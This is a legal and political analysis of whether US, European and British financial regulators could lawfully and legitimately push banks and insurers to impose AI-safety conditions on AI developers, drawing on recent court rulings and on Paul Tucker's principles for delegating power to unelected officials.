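Officials who press a bank or insurer to change another company's conduct may lack the statutory power to do so, or may use a power they do have for a purpose the constitution forbids. Since 2022 the US Supreme Court has tightened the statutory limit and restated the constitutional one. European and British courts usually give financial authorities more discretion.

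### West Virginia v. EPA

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued the Clean Power Plan, which set carbon limits for existing power plants. The Clean Air Act required the agency to base such limits on the "best system of emission reduction". The EPA had usually interpreted this as better equipment or operation at each plant, but this time it also assumed that the industry would shift generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. A coal plant could meet the limits only by running less or by paying for cleaner power elsewhere. The EPA expected coal's share of American electricity to fall from 38% in 2014 to 27% in 2030.

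In West Virginia v. EPA (June 2022), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress had not authorised the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to base power-plant emissions limits on a shift from coal to gas and renewables. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims power over a matter of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress, not just a plausible reading of its statute. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that the EPA had found the power in a little-used provision, that Congress had repeatedly declined to pass a similar scheme, and that the agency had no special expertise in how the country should generate electricity. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that Congress uses broad words such as "system" so that agencies can deal with problems it did not foresee.

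A bank regulator would face much the same problem if it used its general powers to decide how companies may develop AI. Its power to stop "unsafe or unsound" practices dates from 1966, it has no expertise in testing AI models, and Congress has debated AI bills for years without giving it that authority.

The Court's 2021 decision on evictions is an even closer parallel. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had forbidden many landlords to evict tenants because it reasoned that evicted people would spread Covid. The Court thought the link between evictions and infection was too indirect for a public health statute to cover. A bank regulator would need a similarly indirect argument to connect the solvency of banks to the design of an AI model.

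The major questions doctrine applies only to large claims of agency power, though the Supreme Court has never set a threshold. In 2023 the Court used it against a plan to cancel about $430 billion of student loans. Requiring banks to check their AI suppliers would be a far smaller claim of power. A rule on lending to AI developers might also fall outside the doctrine, because developers get so little of their money from banks. An agency could therefore more easily defend measures that have little effect on developers.

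### Loper Bright

From 1984, American courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended it in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The case concerned a rule that required herring boats to carry observers who monitored the catch, and to pay them up to an estimated $710 a day, although the fisheries statute did not say that herring boats had to pay. The Court held, 6–3, that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may consider the agency's view.

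The Supreme Court still relied on *Loper Bright* (2024) two years later. The summary of *Trump v. Cook* (2026) quotes the earlier ruling's instruction that judges must "independently interpret the statute" even when Congress has given an official discretion. When the Court heard *Loper Bright*, Justice Kagan used AI as her example of a subject that changes too fast for Congress to write precise laws, and asked whether judges should fill the gaps.

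Congress never defined "unsafe or unsound". Regulators have long used a description from 1966, under which a practice is unsafe if it departs from prudent banking and could cause abnormal loss to the bank, its shareholders or the deposit insurance fund. In October 2025 the OCC, which supervises national banks, and the FDIC, the deposit insurer, proposed a narrower definition based on material harm to the bank's finances. Neither version includes harm to the public, so a judge interpreting the statute afresh would probably ask only whether a loan to an AI developer endangered the bank.

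*Loper Bright* leaves agencies more freedom where Congress has plainly given them a choice, as it has with bank capital requirements. A federal appeals court threw out an OCC capital order in 1983, and later that year Congress let regulators set each bank's minimum capital at the level they judge necessary "in their discretion". A capital surcharge on loans to AI developers would be easier to defend than a ban on lending, but a 50% increase in the risk weight would raise the cost of such a loan by only about 0.26 percentage points.

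### NRA v. Vullo

The leading case on pressure through insurers concerns the National Rifle Association (NRA), an American gun-rights group. The NRA offered its members insurance that Lockton administered and Chubb and Lloyd's underwrote. One policy, Carry Guard, broke New York law by covering gun owners for some intentional crimes, and the NRA had promoted it without a licence. Maria Vullo, who ran the New York Department of Financial Services, began investigating in October 2017.

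The Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) recounts the NRA's allegations against Maria Vullo, then head of New York's Department of Financial Services. Thirteen days after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, on 14 February 2018, Vullo allegedly told Lloyd's executives that she wanted to weaken the NRA and that her department would be "less interested" in unrelated infractions if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. In April she wrote to the insurers and banks she regulated, urging them to review their ties to the NRA and manage the "reputational risks". Lloyd's, Chubb and Lockton later agreed not to provide NRA-endorsed insurance, even where it was lawful, and paid fines totalling $13.3 million.

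The justices held unanimously that these facts, if true, violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Vullo could criticise the NRA and enforce insurance law, but she could not threaten insurers to punish the NRA for its views, even though the policies were illegal. An offer to overlook other violations was as coercive as a threat.

Courts judge such cases by the official's authority, the wording of the message, any mention of consequences and how the recipient reacted. The Supreme Court also explained that pressure on intermediaries works so well because an insurer cares less about a customer's message than the customer does, so it gives in sooner. It added that when an official makes the threat in a private meeting, voters have little chance to hold the official to account.

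Vullo did not have to pay damages, because in July 2025 a federal appeals court gave her qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they violated a clearly established right. Mealey's *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (2025) reports that the court found the link between enforcing the law against an insurer and infringing the NRA's speech "markedly attenuated". The Supreme Court declined to hear the NRA's appeal in February 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. An official who did the same today would have a weaker claim to immunity, because the 2024 ruling made the principle plain.

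The ruling does not forbid officials to work through insurers. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson stressed in a separate opinion that coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment, since all law enforcement involves some. If New York's superintendent told insurers not to cover AI developers that had refused outside safety testing, she would be responding to the companies' conduct, and a court would ask whether state insurance law authorized the instruction.

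*Vullo* would apply if a regulator singled out one developer because it had lobbied against a safety bill. Under the usual test for retaliation, the developer must first show that its speech was a substantial or motivating reason for the regulator's action. The regulator then wins if she can prove that she would have done the same without that speech. A written testing standard that covered every developer would help her prove this in a way that a private conversation with one insurer would not.

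Developers could also argue that a model's output is speech, though the law on this is unsettled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, declined at that stage to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech. A condition restricting the opinions a model may express would be much more vulnerable to this argument than a test of whether the model can help someone make a pathogen.

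### From Operation Choke Point to the debanking rules

No court gave a final ruling on whether Operation Choke Point, the Justice Department's campaign over banks' dealings with payday lenders, was lawful. Payday lenders also had reason to blame the bank regulators, because in 2011 the FDIC had published a list of merchants it linked to high-risk activity that included payday loans and gun sales alongside Ponzi schemes. The lenders' trade association sued the regulators in 2014, arguing that they had stigmatized its members and driven them out of the banking system without a hearing. A judge let part of the case proceed. The case ended in settlements in 2019, in which the FDIC acknowledged that some employees had acted against its policies.

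On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14331, which opposes "debanking", the refusal of bank services to people because of their politics, religion or lawful business. It gave regulators 180 days to remove reputation risk from their guidance and told them to look for banks that had debanked customers. In December the OCC reported that nine of the largest banks had restricted lawful industries, including coal, oil and firearms, in ways it considered inappropriate. A bank that refused AI developers on ethical grounds could now attract the same criticism, even if no official had asked it to refuse them.

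The OCC and FDIC then issued a final rule, published in April (Federal Register, 2026) and effective 9 June, that bars them from criticising a bank over reputation risk. They may not "require, instruct, or encourage" a bank to drop a customer or change a contract on that ground, and they may not raise its capital requirement for that reason. The rule defines reputation risk as anything that could hurt the public's view of a bank for reasons not clearly and directly related to its financial or operational condition. The definition applies whatever name a regulator uses, so an examiner could not avoid the rule by calling the same concern "AI safety risk".

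The agencies also may not act against a bank to discourage, "for political reasons", a lawful business that their staff dislike. They defend the change with evidence from their own files that the OCC's reputation ratings did not help predict which banks would fail once it accounted for its standard ratings of a bank's condition. A customer's bad name can set off withdrawals, but the agencies answer that the danger then shows up as a shortage of cash, which examiners already monitor.

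For AI, the exception in the definition matters as much as the ban. A supervisor may still object that a bank's fraud checks depend on an untested model, or that a developer may not repay its loan. An objection that the developer's products frighten people is hard to defend under the rule. An objection that those products might kill people has more moral weight but is hardly easier to defend under the rule.

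The rule covers only the OCC and the FDIC, which made it. The Federal Reserve dropped reputation risk from its examinations in June 2025 and proposed a similar rule in February 2026, which it was expected to finalise, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026). Mondo Visione's *US Federal Bank Agencies Remove Additional References to Reputation Risk* (2026) records that the agencies have also deleted the term from documents they share. A later administration could repeal all this, but it would have to propose the repeal, take comments and give reasons.

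### Who controls the regulators

The president now has more say over how American agencies use their powers. In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), although the statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down that protection 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had upheld it. The majority reasoned that officials who carry out the law must answer to the president, who answers to voters.

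The decision concerns only the FTC, but dozens of other agencies have similar protections against removal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. The Comptroller of the Currency, who heads the OCC, already had little protection. A president who wanted banks to press AI developers could therefore appoint regulators willing to attempt it, and the next president could replace them with regulators who would abandon the policy.

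The Federal Reserve is the only exception so far to the rule in *Slaughter*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). On the same day as *Slaughter*, the justices ruled 5–4 in *Trump v. Cook* that the president had not lawfully removed Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, because he gave her no proper notice or chance to respond. They upheld the governors' protection from removal without cause and traced it to the independence of the national banks that Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816.

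In a footnote in *Cook*, the justices wrote that they "do not suggest" Congress could give the Federal Reserve more regulatory powers that are "attenuated from monetary policy". The footnote leaves the question open, so Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026) goes too far in reading it as a statement that Congress may not do so. Still, if Congress put the Federal Reserve in charge of AI safety, it would invite a lawsuit over whether the Federal Reserve's governors could keep their independence. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in dissent whether all the Federal Reserve's existing regulatory powers are close enough to monetary policy, and bank supervision is the most obvious one to question.

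An executive order of February 2025 requires independent agencies to submit important rules to the White House for review. It exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its supervision and regulation of banks.

### State insurance law

The US president has far less influence over insurance than over banking, because the states regulate insurance. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute does not override a state law made to regulate the business of insurance unless the statute "specifically relates" to that business. The Federal Insurance Office in the Treasury can collect information and advise, but it does not supervise insurers.

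An official who wanted to reach AI developers through their insurers would start with a state insurance commissioner. Large developers would mostly buy from lightly regulated surplus-lines insurers, and under a 2010 federal law only the policyholder's home state may regulate such a sale. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California, so that state's commissioner would have jurisdiction over much of the market. But a commissioner would probably need a new state law to demand that insurers require safety tests.

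Federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for a proposal for federal legislation. An executive order cannot itself cancel a state law, and Congress had probably not passed a general override by December 2026.

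If Congress passed a statute preempting state AI laws, its effect on insurance would depend on what each state law regulated. A rule that insurers must inspect the AI developers they cover governs the relationship between insurer and customer, so the McCarran-Ferguson Act would probably protect it from a federal AI statute that never mentioned insurance. A rule that developers must buy cover governs the developers, and a state would have trouble presenting it as insurance regulation. Congress could also leave insurance law alone and limit the lawsuits people can bring against developers. Developers would still have to buy cover, but insurers would have few claims to pay and little reason to inspect them.

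### The European Central Bank

The European Central Bank (ECB) must support the EU's general economic policies "without prejudice" to price stability. The treaties tie this duty to the Union's wider aims, which include a high level of environmental protection and scientific and technological advance. The duty, which lawyers usually call the secondary objective, ranks below price stability, so the ECB may not accept higher inflation to pursue it. A duty to support policy also assumes that someone else has made the policy. The ECB could therefore cite the EU's AI Act, but it could not use this duty to justify an AI policy of its own.

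The ECB supervises banks under a separate 2013 regulation, which requires it to keep supervision apart from monetary policy. An ECB supervisor who cited the secondary objective to a bank would be relying on a duty that the treaty sets out for monetary policy and central banking rather than for supervision.

When the Court of Justice of the EU reviews an ECB measure, it mainly asks whether the measure's aims and instruments fall within the ECB's powers and whether the measure is proportionate, meaning suitable for the aim and no more intrusive than necessary. On complex economic questions, the judges check only that the ECB made no manifest error and gave adequate reasons. *Gauweiler* (2015) upheld the ECB's plan to buy the bonds of struggling governments on this basis, and *Weiss* (2018) upheld its large bond purchases. In both cases the judges accepted that a monetary measure may have large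 effects on the wider economy.

In May 2020, Germany's Constitutional Court refused to follow the *Weiss* judgment because it found the review too lenient. It demanded that the ECB show it had weighed the side effects on savers, borrowers and others. The dispute ended after the ECB supplied documents, but it means the ECB would need to give careful written reasons for a measure with side effects on AI companies. No EU court seems to have decided how far the ECB may go on its secondary objective alone.

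Supervisors lose more often on narrower points. In 2018 the EU's General Court annulled ECB decisions that had refused six French banks favourable treatment of certain deposits, because the ECB had misread the law and had not examined the risk properly. Guidance is harder to challenge in court. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that a French banking federation could not sue directly to annul European Banking Authority guidelines because they were not binding, although a national court could ask it to rule on their validity. The court said the authority must stay within the limits legislators had set, and found that it had.

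### Remit letters and secondary objectives in Britain

British law also ranks objectives, but ministers can change the content of the lower-ranked ones. The chancellor does this in yearly remit letters to the Bank of England's policy committees. A letter may also recommend specific steps to the Financial Policy Committee, which must respond and explain any refusal.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has a weaker tie to ministers. Parliament gave it the main objectives of keeping firms sound and protecting policyholders, a secondary objective of promoting competition and, in 2023, another secondary objective of promoting the international competitiveness and growth of the economy. The chancellor can write to the PRA about economic policy, and the PRA must consider the letter but need not follow it. Ministers could not use such a letter to change the statutory objectives so that AI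 safety counted for more than growth.

The Financial Policy Committee can direct the PRA only through tools that Parliament has approved. One of them raises capital requirements for particular sectors, but it covers only residential property, commercial property and lending within the financial system. For AI companies, the committee could only make a recommendation, which the PRA could decline if it gave reasons.

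Courts in Britain ask whether an authority stayed within its statute, acted for a proper purpose and followed a fair and rational process, but they seldom question its economic judgement. In 2009 campaigners asked the High Court to review the Treasury's refusal to make the Royal Bank of Scotland, which the state then largely owned, take climate change and human rights into account in its lending. The judge refused permission because ministers had been free to choose a commercial policy, even with a controlling stake in the bank.

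### One instruction, three legal systems

Suppose a supervisor tells every bank not to lend to AI developers without outside safety testing. Its reason could be that untested models endanger the public or that their developers are less likely to repay.

In the United States the first reason would almost certainly fail. A judge would interpret "unsafe or unsound" independently, as *Loper Bright* requires, and conclude that the phrase gives supervisors a power to protect banks. If the instruction threatened to cut off much of the industry's funding, the major questions doctrine would also count against it. *Vullo* would matter little unless emails showed that the supervisor meant to punish a critic, because the instruction concerns testing and treats all developers alike.

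The second reason fits the statute, and even the reputation-risk rule allows it, since repayment is a financial matter. But the OCC would need evidence, and nobody has a record of AI developers defaulting because they skipped a test. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October 2026, before its share sale. A court could well find it arbitrary to treat such a borrower as a poor credit risk because of its testing policy. The OCC would also have to propose the rule and consider comments first, because it could not bind every bank by letter.

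A state could try instead. New York's superintendent supervises state-chartered banks and is not bound by the federal rule on reputation risk. But most of the largest American banks, including JPMorgan Chase's main bank, have national charters, and federal law reserves their examination largely to the OCC, so a state ban would miss them.

The ECB's supervisors have a power that looks closer to the instruction, since they can restrict activities that pose excessive risks to a bank's own soundness. But they must decide bank by bank, hear the bank first and give reasons, and they may issue regulations only to organise how they carry out their tasks. A general ban on lending to one kind of borrower would exceed these powers. The ECB could not easily rely on the AI Act either, because the Act puts the European Commission in charge of the companies that build general-purpose models.

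A softer ECB measure would probably survive a legal challenge. Supervisors could add guidance that banks should find out whether an AI borrower's models have been tested by outsiders and consider how the answer affects the chance of repayment. If a bank ignored the question altogether, the ECB could treat that as weak risk management, much as it did with climate risk.

The PRA has the widest rule-making power. It can adopt any rule it thinks necessary or expedient for the soundness of firms, after consulting and publishing a cost-benefit analysis, and a court would be slow to overrule its judgement about credit risk. But the PRA would have to explain how a flat ban served its growth objective, and its cost-benefit analysis would show banks giving up profitable loans to avoid losses that nobody could measure. If the PRA gave the danger to the public as its main reason, a bank could argue that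 it was using its powers for an improper purpose, and a supporting letter from the chancellor would not remove that objection.

A version that only asked banks to check a developer's testing and consider it when judging whether the loan will be repaid could be lawful in all three places. The bank that has lent $1 billion to a developer with a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of ruin could comply by reading the test report, or noting that there is none, and then adding 0.1 percentage points to the interest rate.

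## Democratic objections to unelected financial authorities

Financial supervisors in the United States, the euro area and the United Kingdom could probably ask banks to read an AI developer's test reports without breaking the law, but unelected officials would still be influencing how companies develop AI. In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, tried to work out when a democracy should accept unelected officials having this kind of power.

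### Tucker's principles for delegation

Tucker thinks representative democracies survive the serious mistakes every government makes because voters can remove the people responsible and keep their faith in the system. Voters cannot remove unelected officials such as central bankers, so anger at them may turn against the system itself. Tucker's principles apply to independent agencies, meaning bodies insulated from the daily politics of both the government and the legislature.

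In *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, an essay for The Regulatory Review, Tucker rejects expertise as a sufficient reason for independence, since experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to politicians. A better reason is that politicians struggle to keep a long-term promise, such as stable prices, when breaking it would win votes. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints the book's seven conditions. After wide public debate, a legislature may delegate a policy to an independent agency only if:

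- legislators can specify the goal;
- society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost;
- politicians would have trouble committing themselves to the policy;
- there is good reason to expect the tools to work, and experts outside the agency can judge them;
- the agency will not make big choices about who gains and loses or about society's values, or shift political power;
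- the legislature is able to oversee the agency;
- society can reward officials with enough esteem to keep them loyal to the goal.

Tucker also sets rules for the agency's design. Outsiders must be able to monitor whether it meets its objective, and if it has several objectives, legislators must rank them. A committee should make the decisions, and its members should have equal votes and serve long, staggered terms.

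Bank supervision already falls short of these standards. Tucker calls it a "trust us" regime, because supervisors say they cannot publish the condition of individual banks and nobody can judge their work until a bank fails. He wants politicians to set or approve how resilient the financial system should be. He also thinks central banks should not try to steer credit, which would rule out making loans more expensive for careless AI developers.

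The ECB got 110 banks to write cyber-defence plans within months, but being good at getting things done does not by itself justify giving financial supervisors more to do. Tucker (2022) argued at a conference of Australia's central bank that a society cannot just give each task to whichever public body would perform it best, because central banks can do an extraordinary number of things.

### The case against a wider remit

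Mervyn King, governor of the Bank of England from 2003 to 2013, complained about the Bank's new net zero remit in the House of Lords within days of the March 2021 budget (King, 2021). In a later debate on the Economic Affairs Committee's report on the Bank, he called for a "cull" of its secondary objectives and remit letters (King, 2024). He said new duties had raised its staff from under 2,000 to over 5,000 and drawn attention away from inflation. He also feared that governors with wide remits would start to act like politicians and court popularity. This objection applies even when elected politicians approve the new duties, since the chancellor had written the net zero remit.

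Robert Skidelsky, an economic historian and member of the Lords, put more of the blame on ministers in *Should Central Banks Have a Green Mandate?* (2021). If the Bank buys the bonds of a hydroelectric company but not those of an oil company, it decides who gets capital, and Skidelsky thinks governments should make such decisions through the tax system and answer for them. A chancellor who asked the Bank to discourage lending to reckless AI developers could likewise claim to have acted, without having to defend a tax or licensing law in Parliament.

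The economist John Cochrane made the broadest objection in a talk to an ECB conference, *Challenges for central banks* (Cochrane, 2020). He argued that central banks have independence on condition that they stay within limited powers. A democracy, likewise, would not let its water company cut off customers the company disapproved of. He suspected that officials had first wanted to make climate policy and then looked for a financial risk to justify it. Once they had done this for climate, he argued, they would struggle to refuse demands to support declining industries or reduce inequality.

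Part of Cochrane's case does not apply to AI. He denied that climate change posed any financial risk within ten years, arguing that risk means unforeseen events and that the climate's path over a decade is well known. Attacks that use AI to exploit software flaws within hours are near-term and hard to foresee. Cochrane listed an engineered disease and a failure of card payments among the disasters that central banks should rehearse for. But he wanted central banks to prepare the financial system for such events, which is different from trying to prevent them by changing what AI companies do.

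He also challenged the ECB to calculate how many degrees of warming its climate plan would prevent. A similar challenge would be harder for a supervisor pressing AI developers to meet, because there is no accepted method for estimating how much its measures would lower the chance of a catastrophe.

Cochrane said he would drop his objections if the EU explicitly gave the ECB the task. King and Skidelsky would still object, because King thinks extra tasks distract a central bank and Skidelsky thinks ministers should do this one themselves. Tucker would accept an explicit mandate only for tasks that meet his conditions.

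Explicit approval can also come at the agency's own request. Jackson and Bailey (2023), in *Facilitating the transition to net zero and institutional change*, found that people at the Bank of England had lobbied for the net zero remit to legitimise climate work already under way. (This Bailey is not the Bank's governor.) Ministers could have refused, so their approval still counted, but it is weaker evidence of what the public wanted.

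### Tucker's conditions and AI catastrophe

Legislators could easily set a goal such as keeping the chance of an AI catastrophe below one in 1,000 a year, but checking whether it was being met would be much harder. The probability of a decade without a catastrophe would be about 99% if the annual risk were exactly one in 1,000, and still about 90% if the risk were ten times higher. A parliamentary committee could therefore learn very little from ten years without a catastrophe, whereas anyone can compare inflation with a 2% target every month.

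American nuclear regulators have a similar problem and partly solve it by comparing engineers' estimates of each plant's accident risk with a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. Nobody can yet make such estimates for AI.

A supporter of delegation could fairly answer that financial crises are also rare, yet Tucker accepts financial stability as a goal. Money and Banking concedes that the Federal Reserve's stability work is hard to monitor but still finds the case for its independence compelling. But bank supervisors can check capital every quarter against the losses of past crises. For AI, legislators could set narrower goals that outsiders can check, such as protecting models from theft or reporting serious incidents on time. However, a developer could meet both goals and still release a model that helped someone make a pathogen.

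Tucker uses financial stability as an example of settled preferences and environmental policy as an example of unsettled ones. He argues that nobody seriously campaigns for more financial crises, while support for environmental policy is "fractured". This contrast depends on how he describes the aims. Hardly anyone wants a ruined climate either, but people disagree about how much to pay to avoid one. Banks and regulators disagree just as strongly about how much capital a safe financial system needs.

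In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. The question did not specify how much slower. The House of Representatives approved a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate rejected it.

Suppose, as a rough example, that delaying AI by a year would postpone medical advances that would have saved 100,000 lives, and that a catastrophe would kill 10 million people. The delay would save lives on balance only if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. People who accepted these figures could still disagree about the delay, because the patients are ill now and the catastrophe may never happen. Banking statutes don't set out how a supervisor should weigh the lives of current patients against those of possible future victims.

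Slower development would also hurt some people and help others. Patients waiting for treatments would lose, as would developers' shareholders and towns that expect jobs from data centres. Workers whom AI would soon replace would gain some time, and people who never use AI would face less danger without giving up much. Large developers might gain from costly safety conditions. A $20 million yearly audit would be 0.06% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, but 40% of revenue for a start-up earning $50 million. Developers in countries beyond the supervisor's reach could catch up, which might shift power between states. A measure that slows development therefore fails Tucker's condition on distribution, while a duty to guard models against theft mostly passes because few people lose from it.

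The commitment problem is the best argument for delegation. King remembers a meeting before the Bank's independence at which the chancellor announced that interest rates would not rise that day and then asked to hear the evidence. A minister who had promised to hold back dangerous models until testers finished would be similarly tempted to decide before the results came in if an election was near or a large developer's share price depended on the release. An official with a secure job could more easily wait. But Tucker points out that governments find it hard to keep promises in almost every field, so this argument alone would justify handing nearly everything to independent agencies.

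Tucker demands instruments that people can confidently expect to work. Financial tools fall well short of this, since a capital surcharge would barely affect the largest developers. There are outside experts on AI safety, but most specialists work for the developers.

Legislators would struggle to oversee financial regulators' work on AI risk. Bank supervisors keep their findings about individual firms confidential, and AI testers keep some results secret because those results could help people make weapons. A committee could hold closed hearings, as legislatures do for intelligence agencies, but voters would learn little from them.

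Concern for reputation would also be a poor guide for the officials in charge. A central banker earns esteem when prices stay stable, but an official who prevents a rare catastrophe has no visible result to point to. Delaying a popular product brings complaints at once, so officials who wanted to be admired would have reason to be lenient.

### Supervision and compulsory insurance compared

A legal duty to buy catastrophe insurance meets more of Tucker's conditions than pressure through bank supervisors does, mainly because legislators would make the largest choices themselves.

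| Tucker's condition | Supervisors press developers through banks | Legislature requires developers to insure |
|---|---|---|
| A goal outsiders can check | No agreed measure of a safe enough model | Anyone with access to the policies can check that each developer holds the required cover |
| Stable preferences | The supervisor would have to guess them | Legislators vote on the amount of cover and answer for it |
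| Commitment problem | The supervisor is insulated from elections | Legislators could suspend the duty under pressure |
| Tools likely to work | Little effect on developers with ample cash | Good results for fuel tanks, no record for AI catastrophes |
| No big choices about winners and losers | The supervisor would choose whom to burden | The law decides who must buy, but an insurer's refusal could stop a developer |
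| Legislative oversight | Confidential findings about each bank | Easy for the duty itself, hard for private policy terms |
| Esteem for officials | Little credit for disasters that never happen | Insurers respond mainly to profit |

Setting the amount of insurance cover is a more political choice than setting most technical rules. A $2 billion limit could leave most victims of a very large disaster unpaid, while a $150 billion limit would probably stop AI development. Voters who disliked either figure could blame the people who chose it.

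In one respect, the comparison makes insurance look more legitimate than it is, because Tucker wrote his conditions for public agencies, and they do not require private insurers to consult the public or publish how they decide. The duty to insure moves the most contentious judgement, whether a developer is safe enough to operate, from officials to companies, where it is just as contentious.

Under another of Tucker's restrictions, an agency may take on a second mission only if it is intrinsically connected to the first, meets the same conditions, and combining the two in one agency produces materially better results. Defending banks against AI-assisted hackers is already part of a bank supervisor's mission. Preventing the misuse of biology has no such connection to that mission, and a bank supervisor has no staff who would do it better than a health or security agency.

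### Van 't Klooster's reply

Tucker's principles rest on a division of labour in which politicians choose the goals and officials find the best way to reach them. The political theorist Jens van 't Klooster argues in *Central Banks* (2025) that this division does not exist in practice. Central banks usually turn a vague objective such as stable prices into a number, as the Federal Reserve did when it chose its own 2% target. They then decide which markets to influence, what interest rate to set and which assets to accept. EU law requires the ECB to lend against adequate collateral but does not define "adequate".

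These decisions raise some people's wealth more than others'. Van 't Klooster cites an estimate that the Bank of England's bond purchases raised the wealth of the poorest tenth of British households by about £3,000 each and the richest tenth by about £350,000. In *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy*, the philosopher Peter Dietsch concluded that monetary policy would violate Tucker's ban on big distributive choices if the ban were strict. He argued that applying it would mean repealing central bank independence, which would be as undesirable as leaving the effects on wealth unchecked.

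Van 't Klooster defends some discretion for unelected officials. Legislators cannot foresee every choice, and they may sensibly leave difficult ones to officials with more time and knowledge. His decisive argument is that the extent of this discretion is itself a political question, so elected legislators should decide it. He also finds the usual democratic objection selective, because private banks decide who gets credit and which industries grow, and few people call that a failure of democracy.

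No mandate settles everything, so the fact that supervisors make value judgements is a weak objection on its own. But an official who decides what "stable prices" means is interpreting a goal that legislators set, whereas a bank supervisor who decided how much danger from AI the public should accept would be setting the goal as well as interpreting it.

Van 't Klooster's decisive argument, that legislators should decide how much discretion officials have, also implies that bank supervisors cannot give themselves more. Even on climate, he doubts that central banks have democratic legitimacy without formal authorisation. He also questions central bankers' expertise, citing a study of 20 central banks between 1950 and 2000 in which 95% of the central bankers were men and 47% had spent their whole careers in finance or government. A career in finance is even less useful preparation for judging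 AI models.

In *Mandates are Never Narrow*, van 't Klooster and Monnet (2024) argue that a central bank does not narrow its mandate by ignoring part of it. The ECB mentioned its duty to support EU policies in only 11 speeches between 1998 and 2019, and ignoring the duty was also a choice. They object that the ECB later "effectively assigned itself a climate mandate" with little say for other EU institutions. They would let the European Parliament and the Council of member states propose priorities but leave the final decision to the ECB. They disagree with Cochrane about what central banks should do for the climate but agree with him that elected politicians should have a say first.

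### Parliamentary resolutions

Some supporters of green central banking think elected politicians have already endorsed it. Positive Money Europe, a campaign group, cites non-binding resolutions that the European Parliament has passed since 2017 in support of the ECB's role against climate change, one of them with the votes of most conservative members. The group adds that EU leaders confirmed Christine Lagarde as the ECB's president after she had told the Parliament that she wanted to phase out carbon-heavy assets.

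A European Parliament resolution is better evidence of public wishes than an official's guess. But it is easy to pass, because members can vote for it without raising money, enacting a law or persuading the member states, which share the power to legislate. The ECB must not take instructions from politicians, so it can follow the resolutions it likes and ignore the rest. If officials cite only the resolutions that support what they already plan to do, they are still making the choice themselves.

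Positive Money Europe notes that the treaty's list of EU aims includes security and innovation as well as the environment, and proposes that the Parliament rank them. The ECB could not base its approach to AI on the list alone, because arguments about AI often set security against innovation. A parliamentary vote to put security first would help the ECB decide how to use its existing powers, but it could not give the ECB power over AI developers.

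### Whether inaction is a choice

The political scientist Monica DiLeo objects to Tucker's demand for settled preferences. In *A framework for central banks navigating political uncertainty in the transition* (DiLeo, 2025), she asks how much agreement would count as a consensus, how detailed it would have to be and why anyone should expect it to last. She adds that democracies pass laws by majority, and that officials should follow the objectives in those laws instead of guessing at the public mood. Avoiding a disputed subject gives the opponents of action what they want, so it is not neutral.

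DiLeo quotes Mario Draghi on his decision, as ECB president, to promise large purchases of governments' bonds during the euro crisis. Draghi was convinced that "there was a far greater risk if we did nothing", but he was defending the currency that the ECB exists to protect. A financial supervisor that ignored AI-assisted attacks on banks would similarly neglect its duty. But it can leave engineered diseases to health and security agencies, just as it leaves road safety to transport officials.

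The argument is stronger where an authority already affects the industry. The ECB's original way of buying corporate bonds favoured polluters, so leaving it unchanged was not neutral. If the Bank of England's work on long-term investment makes AI expansion cheaper, the Bank cannot claim that only considering the dangers would be political. To be consistent, the Bank should explain both the cheaper expansion and its dangers to ministers, who can decide whether they still want the investment.

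DiLeo's own standard also limits what supervisors can do about AI. She wants central banks to follow the objectives that legislators gave them, and a bank supervisor's objectives concern banks. Under her argument, supervisors can act within their mandate without prior consensus, but they do not gain a new mandate.

### The emergency argument

Democracies usually learn by trying a policy and correcting it, which Tucker counts among their values, but nobody could correct a mistake that killed most of humanity. Someone might therefore argue that whoever can reduce the risk of irreversible harm should do so and let the results justify their actions.

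VoxEU's *Climate change and central banks* argues that governments may use central banks to fight climate change, as they may to fund a total war, because climate change may also threaten a political community's survival and central banks have some useful tools against it. It argues that governments may not use central banks to run industrial policy or reduce inequality, however important those aims are.

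For AI, this limit excludes most of what California's SB 53 calls catastrophic, because the law's definition includes incidents that kill 51 people, which would not threaten a country's survival. It still allows for the worst cases, such as human extinction, which some AI researchers consider possible. But the argument also requires regulators to have effective tools, and bank supervisors have few that would affect the largest developers. War can also threaten a country's survival, but few people would accept a central bank that tried to control nuclear weapons.

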